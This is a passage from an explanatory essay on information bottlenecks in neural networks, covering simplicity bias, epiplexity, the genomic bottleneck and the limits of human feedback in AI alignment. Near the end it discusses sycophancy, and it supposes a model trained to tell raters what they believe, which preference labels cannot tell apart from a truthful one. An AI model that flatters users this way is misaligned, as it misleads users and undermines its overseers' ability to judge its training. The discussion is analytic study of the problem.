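| Shape | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| Colour | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 50% |

Both codes retain 1 bit of information about the input, so in the 90% case the shape code scores better at every positive β. The score is a sound guide to what a network should represent, but real networks do not always use the better-scoring code.

*What shapes feature representations?* trained image classifiers on pictures in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. When those features were colour and shape, colour was much easier to decode from the trained network, and when they were shape and texture, shape was much easier to decode. In some layers, the other feature was harder to decode than it had been before training. The features that were easier to decode after training were also easier to decode from an untrained network. Mutual information with the label could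 not predict which feature would be easier to decode after training, because it was the same for both, but this property of the architecture and its starting weights did.

Another experiment in the same study used lists of 32 binary digits. Half the digits held an easy feature, which a single layer can compute, and the other half held a hard one that needs at least one hidden layer. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time throughout, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time. Because both features are binary, those rates mean the easy feature carried 0.28 bits of information about the label and the hard one 0.53. The network had only 256 training examples, which may have made the hard feature especially difficult to learn.

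Separate runs also differed in how they encoded a feature. For each network, the researchers measured how far apart the activations were for every pair of pictures, then correlated these distances between networks. The average correlation was 0.62 between two networks trained to recognise shape and 0.41 between two trained to recognise texture. Two untrained networks had a correlation of 0.62. Even if a theory correctly predicted that a network would represent texture, much about the representation would vary between runs.

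### Relying on one feature alone

Networks can rely almost entirely on the easier of two features, even when both predict the class. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made pictures by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks classified the pictures perfectly. Shuffling the photographs among the pictures hardly changed the networks' outputs, but shuffling the digits left them unable to tell the classes apart. Yet one of the same architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

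They then made the simple feature less reliable than the complex ones. Each input had 50 numbers. One of them predicted the label 95% of the time with a single cut between high and low values. Each of the other 49 determined the label completely, but its range had seven intervals that alternated between the classes, so predicting the label from it took six cuts. Networks of six sizes reached about 95% accuracy on new data, and fell to 50% when the researchers scrambled the simple number. When the simple number was left out of the data, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%. The simple rule has 0.71 bits of information about the label and each complex number has 1 bit, so the networks learned a worse solution by both the bottleneck's standard and ordinary accuracy.

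Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for a network with one hidden layer and a complex feature that takes only the values −1, 0 and 1. Training hardly changes the weights on that feature. If 0 belongs to one class, and −1 and 1 occur equally often in the other, the feature averages zero in both classes. This may explain the result, because increasing the feature's weight at the start of training would barely help on average, while increasing the weight on the simple feature helps immediately. By the time the network could use the complex feature, the simple one may already have removed most of the error.

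These datasets exaggerate the contrast between features, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their conclusions hold more widely. They found the same bias with several optimisers, with dropout and with weight penalties. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that one can find networks that use the photographs in the same task. The data alone therefore don't determine the bias, so a prediction about features has to account for the training procedure.

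### How easily a network can learn a feature

Recent work distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how often it matches the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract and use it). Label information reflects predictivity, but the bottleneck objective doesn't account for availability, because it treats a feature that takes one layer to compute the same as one that takes ten.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure availability. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several proposals, including how well a simple classifier can decode the feature before training and the length of the shortest program that computes it. Its experiments use features that depend on whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and measure availability by the string's length. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the neural tangent kernel, a table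 of how strongly a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. A feature is more available if it aligns with the patterns the network learns fastest according to this table. Calculating this requires the network as well as the data.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the choice between features by a different kind of compression. It compares rules by the total number of bits needed to describe the rule and then the labels given the rule. For example, suppose a rule based on colour takes 10 bits to describe and one based on shape takes 500. If colour matches the label 90% of the time, correcting the colour rule's mistakes takes 0.47 bits per label, while the shape rule makes no mistakes. For 100 pictures, the colour rule needs 57 bits in total and the shape rule needs 500. The shape rule needs fewer bits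 only after about 1,045 pictures. If colour always matches the label, the colour rule needs fewer bits however many pictures there are.

Marty and colleagues tested this prediction on partly artificial data and found that networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor. Their account could also explain the earlier experiments. With 256 examples, choosing a feature that matches 90% of the time over one that matches 80% saves only about 65 bits, which may not offset the extra bits needed to describe the harder rule. In the data with 50 numbers, a complex feature saves 1 bit per label when it is the only option but just 0.29 bits when the simple one is available, so switching to it would take about three and a half times as many examples as learning it alone. Neither experiment tested this explanation. The account also requires knowing how many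 bits each rule takes to describe, and for a real network that depends on what its architecture and optimiser make easy.

### What a limited reader can use

Another way to repair the bottleneck is to count only the information that a chosen kind of decoder can use. This usable information is the amount by which the best decoder of that kind can lower its prediction loss when given T. If T has one unit for shape and one for colour, it has 1 bit of information about the earlier label that is "yes" only for a red circle or a blue square. But a linear classifier can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer computes whether the shape and colour form one of those two pairs, the usable information rises to 1 bit.

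Usable information can therefore increase with depth, which the data processing inequality rules out for mutual information. This fits the invertible networks of Jacobsen and colleagues, in which simple classifiers became more accurate with depth although no layer lost or gained information about the image. Usable information also distinguishes an easily read code from an encrypted one. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) redefines both terms of the bottleneck using usable information, which requires choosing a decoder. For a hidden layer, a natural choice is any function the remaining layers could compute, so the measure depends on the architecture. When colour and shape always match, however, a decoder may be able to read either one equally well, in which case usable information again does not favour either.

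Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the observer's computing time instead. Among programs that run within the limit, they look for the one that minimises the program's length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using it. The length of this program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that the observer can learn. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which the observer has to treat as random.

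A pseudorandom generator shows how time-bounded entropy and epiplexity differ from the measures of ordinary information theory. Suppose it stretches a 128-bit random seed into a million bits. The output has at most 128 bits of entropy, because the seed determines all of it. But for an observer who lacks the seed and the time to search for it, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. The epiplexity is almost zero, because the output has no pattern that the observer could learn. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has low time-bounded entropy and low epiplexity.

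In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with a quantity close to the prequential regret that Yang and colleagues used, though they also have a more rigorous estimate that is harder to compute. They report that epiplexity tracks performance on other tasks, and they recommend it mainly for choosing training data.

A version of epiplexity for labelled data measures the length of the program that predicts the label from the picture. With the program lengths assumed above, and enough computing time for either rule, the epiplexity of the labels is 10 bits for a small training set and jumps to 500 once the set has more than about 1,045 pictures. Unlike the bottleneck, this measure reflects the fact that a larger set gives the observer a reason to learn about shape. But if colour always matches the label, epiplexity stays at 10 bits and the best program uses colour. Finzi and colleagues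 stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether it will help with a particular task. They also mention that one could restrict the programs to those that a given architecture and optimiser can reach. That would come closer to predicting a training run, but identifying those programs may require doing the training.

### Comparing collections of pictures

We can choose shape over colour because some relationships hold in more places than others. Suppose colour matches shape 90% of the time in one collection of pictures and 60% of the time in another. A red picture is then a circle with probability 0.9 in the first collection and 0.6 in the second, while a picture with a round outline is always a circle. Requiring a representation to support the same predictions in both collections therefore rules out a code for colour alone but allows a code for shape.

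A code for both shape and colour also passes, because once the shape is known, the colour makes no difference to the prediction. A penalty on input information can then remove the colour. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja et al., 2021) combines the two requirements. The bottleneck favours a smaller code, while the preference for shape comes from a record of which collection each picture belongs to and from the assumption that the relationship we care about is the one that stays the same across collections. If colour matched shape perfectly in both collections, these requirements would again not distinguish a code for shape from a code for colour. To choose between them, we would need pictures in which shape and colour don't match, or someone who could say which of the two the label was supposed to describe.

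## The narrow channel between designers and what a model learns

Saying whether a label refers to shape or colour takes one bit, because there are two possibilities. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, often use "information bottleneck" to mean a shortage of such bits. The talk *the big picture of alignment talk part 1* describes the central challenge of alignment as getting enough bits about human values to narrow a search to solutions compatible with those values.

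The underlying idea is channel capacity. A channel that can deliver N different messages carries at most log₂ N bits per message, and the receiver can use a message to choose among at most N options. In alignment, the sender is a designer or evolution, and the message helps determine which mind results. In Tishby and colleagues' method, by contrast, the bottleneck lies between an input and its representation, and the bits describe one input at a time.

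A system can be narrow in one sense and wide in the other. In the four-picture task, choosing any one of the four codes takes 2 bits, but the constant code keeps 0 bits about each picture and the full copy keeps 2. Alignment researchers use "narrow" in a sense closer to I(φ;S), the information that a trained encoder carries about its training set, than to I(X;T).

### A genome too small for a wiring diagram

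The standard example comes from biology. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) introduced the term "genomic bottleneck" for the mismatch between the size of the genome and the complexity of the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold, even if all of it described the brain.

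A genome can specify every connection in a small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neuron connects to which needs about 91,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million. The human genome has to rely on rules instead. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire up a grid of any size. Zador also gives the example of a rule to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This instruction is short, but the resulting network could be extremely complicated. The human genome's 6 billion bits therefore limit how many different brains it could specify, but not how complicated each one can be.

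### Growing a network from a few thousand numbers

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested whether a small "genome" could specify a working artificial network. They gave every unit in a network a binary label. A much smaller network, called the g-network, takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of units produces all the weights of the large network.

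They trained the two networks in turn, first the large network on its task for a while, then the g-network to predict the resulting weights. The large network then started again from the predicted weights, and the cycle repeated. After 500 cycles, they tested the large network on new images using the g-network's predicted weights, without further training.

| Task | Compression of the weights | Accuracy straight from the g-network | Accuracy after ordinary training |
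|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights gets about 10% on either task. When the researchers shuffled the weights generated for the digit task, accuracy fell to that level, so the g-network had learned where the weights go, not just their typical sizes.

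The smallest of these genomes has 613 numbers, and the one with 94% accuracy has 1,973. At 32 bits per number, the larger genome holds about 63,000 bits. Memorising random labels for the 60,000 training digits would take about 199,000 bits, more than this genome can hold. But the restriction did not make the network generally useful. When Shuvaev and colleagues used the network as the starting point for learning to recognise clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than one with random weights.

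Compression worked better with the photographs. A network generated from the CIFAR-10 genome learned to read house numbers as quickly as one that started with all the original weights, although the genome was 92 times smaller. Transferring only the first two layers through the genome led to faster learning than copying them directly. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch, probably because those layers were specialised for the original classes.

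Simulated cheetahs controlled by networks trained in the ordinary way often tumbled or slid on their backs. Those controlled by networks from a g-network ran normally, and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. This is the best evidence that the genome limit discourages solutions that depend on quirks of the training environment, though the network had only about 6,000 weights and the compression was 4.9-fold. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that recurrent networks built this way performed as well as directly trained ones on two tasks, and that their weights were far more compressible.

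Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that the genome acts as an information bottleneck. Their objective, which adds the network's error before further training to a multiple of the genome's size, resembles the 1999 information bottleneck objective. However, the penalty applies to the description of the weights, so it does not limit how much information about an image the activations contain.

### Learned concepts without a known address

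Unlike a real genome, the g-network has the advantage of learning directly from the trained weights. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic. What an animal learns during its life does not rewrite the genes it passes on.

Some alignment researchers argue that the genome therefore cannot refer directly to most of the concepts a brain learns. They compare the genome to a designer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of trees, but before training nobody knows which units will encode it or how, so the designer cannot write code that reads it and rewards the AI accordingly. Similarly, a child learns what death is long after the genome has had most of its effect. A gene cannot specify "feel afraid when this circuit is active" if the circuit forms in an unpredictable place.

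The genome can encode connections to cells in predictable locations, such as those that carry signals from the eye. It could wire a crude face detector to those cells and connect the detector to a reward. Learned concepts are less likely to form in the same place every time. In people blind from birth, the brain's functional areas are arranged differently, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would probably miss it. On this view, the genome specifies fairly simple things, such as learning rules and basic rewards, and values like caring about one's family develop from them indirectly.

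At 37 bits per neuron, the genome's 6 billion bits could hold about 160 million addresses, so this argument does not depend on a lack of space. The difficulty is that evolution has no way to select the right address in advance.

One reply is that the genome doesn't need to specify where the brain stores a concept if it can supply a simple stand-in for that concept. A newly hatched chick follows a large moving object nearby, which in nature is nearly always its parent. The chick then learns to recognise that particular parent, and the learned concept takes over from the crude detector. A chick can also become attached to a human or a glider, as we would expect if the detector were crude.

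Another reply is that animals regulated hunger and responded to danger long before they had a cortex. As the cortex learns to predict these bodily signals, its concepts become connected to them, so the sight of a stranger with a weapon can set off an old fear response. Defenders of the original argument accept that some of this probably happens, but doubt that it gives the genome reliable access to particular concepts. The examples suggest that simple signals can point to learned concepts when the early environment is normal. In an abnormal environment, the signal attaches to whatever occurs with it.

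### Whether the genome's size matters

Alignment researchers also disagree about whether the size of the genome limits how much evolution can pass on. Some argue that the genome holds so little information that each person has to relearn what their parents knew, and that humans would be worse at unfamiliar tasks if evolution had been able to pass on more. Critics reply that most of the genome is junk, so evolution had plenty of room for more inherited information if it had improved survival. Genome size also varies greatly between species. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, and suggests that our smaller one may be an advantage.

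A genome with spare length may still lack room for more useful information, though. Mutations in junk DNA do no harm, but natural selection has to keep removing harmful mutations from the useful parts. If one child in eight survives to reproduce, selection supplies at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits per generation, for correcting errors across the whole genome. If mutations destroy more useful information than that, the genome gradually loses function. The critics answer that each useful gene only has to improve survival enough to outweigh its own mutations, which burdens inheritance but sets no fixed limit on the total useful information. The 3-bit calculation is too rough to settle the question.

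Both sides can agree that getting information into and out of the genome is a more important obstacle. A parent's brain cannot write what it has learned into the genome, and the genome can affect a child's brain only indirectly, through development. A longer genome would not solve either problem.

### Wide and narrow channels in AI training

This bottleneck is a reason to doubt that lessons from evolution apply to AI. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues against using human evolution to predict a sudden jump in AI capabilities. It estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years, assuming two per second. In most animals, almost everything learned disappears at death. Humans preserve some of it through culture, and the essay calculates that preserving even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns would let culture advance about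 100,000 times faster than evolution. In AI training, the optimiser changes the network's weights directly and keeps the changes, so there is no comparable bottleneck.

The objection is correct about the channel from the training data to the weights. The smallest OLMo 2 model has about 1 billion weights and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Even if each token supplied only 1 bit of new information, the total would be more than 600 times the capacity of the human genome. The model can't retain all of it, because its weights, at 16 bits each, hold about 16 billion bits, but that is still more than the genome holds.

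However, the designers of a language model write very little of this text. They choose which text to include and then try to shape the model's behaviour, often by asking people which of two responses is better. 100,000 of these answers carry at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, and they carry less if they are predictable. If a model can already predict each answer with 90% confidence, and is right 90% of the time, each answer adds only 0.47 bits on average, or 47,000 bits in total.

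A narrow channel can still have large effects when it selects among things the model has already learned. Suppose one of eight trained models answers 90% of questions correctly and the others 10%. Telling someone which to use takes 3 bits and raises the score by 80 percentage points. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing among N finished candidates supplies at most log₂ N bits about what counts as a correct answer, if nobody used the answers to produce the candidates, and notes that so few bits can correspond to a large difference in score. For the same reason, fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour even when its excess description length is small.

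The essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* goes further and argues that human values are learnable only because evolution compressed motivation into a few simple signals. It uses a formula for learning goals from demonstrations, and finds that 10 dimensions of value require about 200 times fewer demonstrations than 1,000 dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions and a long planning horizon, the formula gives about 20 billion demonstrations. The essay treats these results as minimums, but the formula only shows how many demonstrations are enough, so a better method might need far fewer.

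A reply to the essay questions the link between simple rewards and simple values. What a brain or network learns also depends on its experience, which is far more complicated than the reward signal. In addition, a short pointer can refer to a complex concept. A language model may have a single direction in its activations for "good", but that direction works only because the rest of the network already contains a concept of goodness. The model may also have a direction for "elephant", but sending an alien a single 16-bit number would not explain what an elephant is.

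### A limit that more labels cannot remove?

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, tries to turn the narrowness of human feedback into a theorem. A person has a goal, forms a judgement based on it, and expresses the judgement as feedback. Information can be lost at either step, so the feedback can carry no more than the narrower step allows. Call that limit C bits, and suppose there are M equally likely goals. In bits, Cao's lower bound is

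average loss ≥ (ε + Δ) · (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M).

Each goal has a suitable action with a loss of at most ε, and an action that suits another goal has a loss of at least ε + Δ. For example, suppose there are 1,024 goals, and the right action has a loss of 0 while any other has a loss of 1. If the feedback carries 1 bit, the average loss is at least 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. With 4 bits, this lower bound falls to 0.5, and with 9 or more it places no restriction on the loss.

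The formula does not include the number of labels, and Cao concludes that collecting more of them cannot bring the loss below this floor. But the number is absent because the model draws a new goal for every label. The learner gets one piece of feedback about that goal before it has to act, and it cannot use earlier labels to work out the current goal. It cannot infer the goal from context either, whereas a language model can often infer much of what someone wants from the request itself.

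Designers usually hope to learn values that stay much the same from one question to the next. If one of the 1,024 goals stayed fixed, ten reliable yes-or-no answers would identify it, as long as each question halved the remaining possibilities. Unreliable raters would have to answer more questions, but the additional answers would help. The theorem therefore describes a real difficulty with one-off requests, but it doesn't rule out learning stable values by collecting more feedback.

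Cao pairs this floor with an upper bound equal to the training loss plus a term for how much the model has learned from its data. Cao's limit on that term also does not shrink as labels accumulate. At 1 bit per label, the limit stays at 0.59 or more, and above about 2.9 bits it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss. The upper bound therefore guarantees little about a model that fits its feedback well.

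Cao also suggests that once a model has extracted what the feedback reveals about people's goals, further training fits the raters' habits. This could help explain sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The explanation is plausible, but it does not follow from the lower bound, and Cao leaves measuring the capacity of real human feedback to future work.

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi proves a different kind of lower bound, on how much communication several agents need to agree approximately on many objectives. Once there are enough agents or objectives, no amount of computing power removes this need. Unlike Cao's bound, it does not imply that further communication is useless.

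### What the bits are about

Counting bits can show that a designer's input doesn't fully explain a model's values. Picking out one of a million equally likely sets of values takes about 20 bits. If a designer supplies 10 bits and the model reliably ends up with the intended set, about 10 more must have come from elsewhere. The pretraining text could have supplied them, or the architecture and optimiser could have made some sets of values much more likely than others from the start.

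Counting bits can't show which concept the model has learned, because capacity is only an upper limit on what a message conveys. Two people with a perfect telephone line but no common language can't explain much to each other. Labels can fail in a similar way when two concepts predict them equally well, as shape and colour did.

Suppose that, in all 100,000 pairs of responses, the true answer is also the one the raters believe. A model that gives true answers and a model that tells raters what they believe would both match every label, so the labels provide no evidence about which one we have trained. A single label, carrying at most one bit, could distinguish them if it came from someone who had checked the facts on a question that most raters get wrong.
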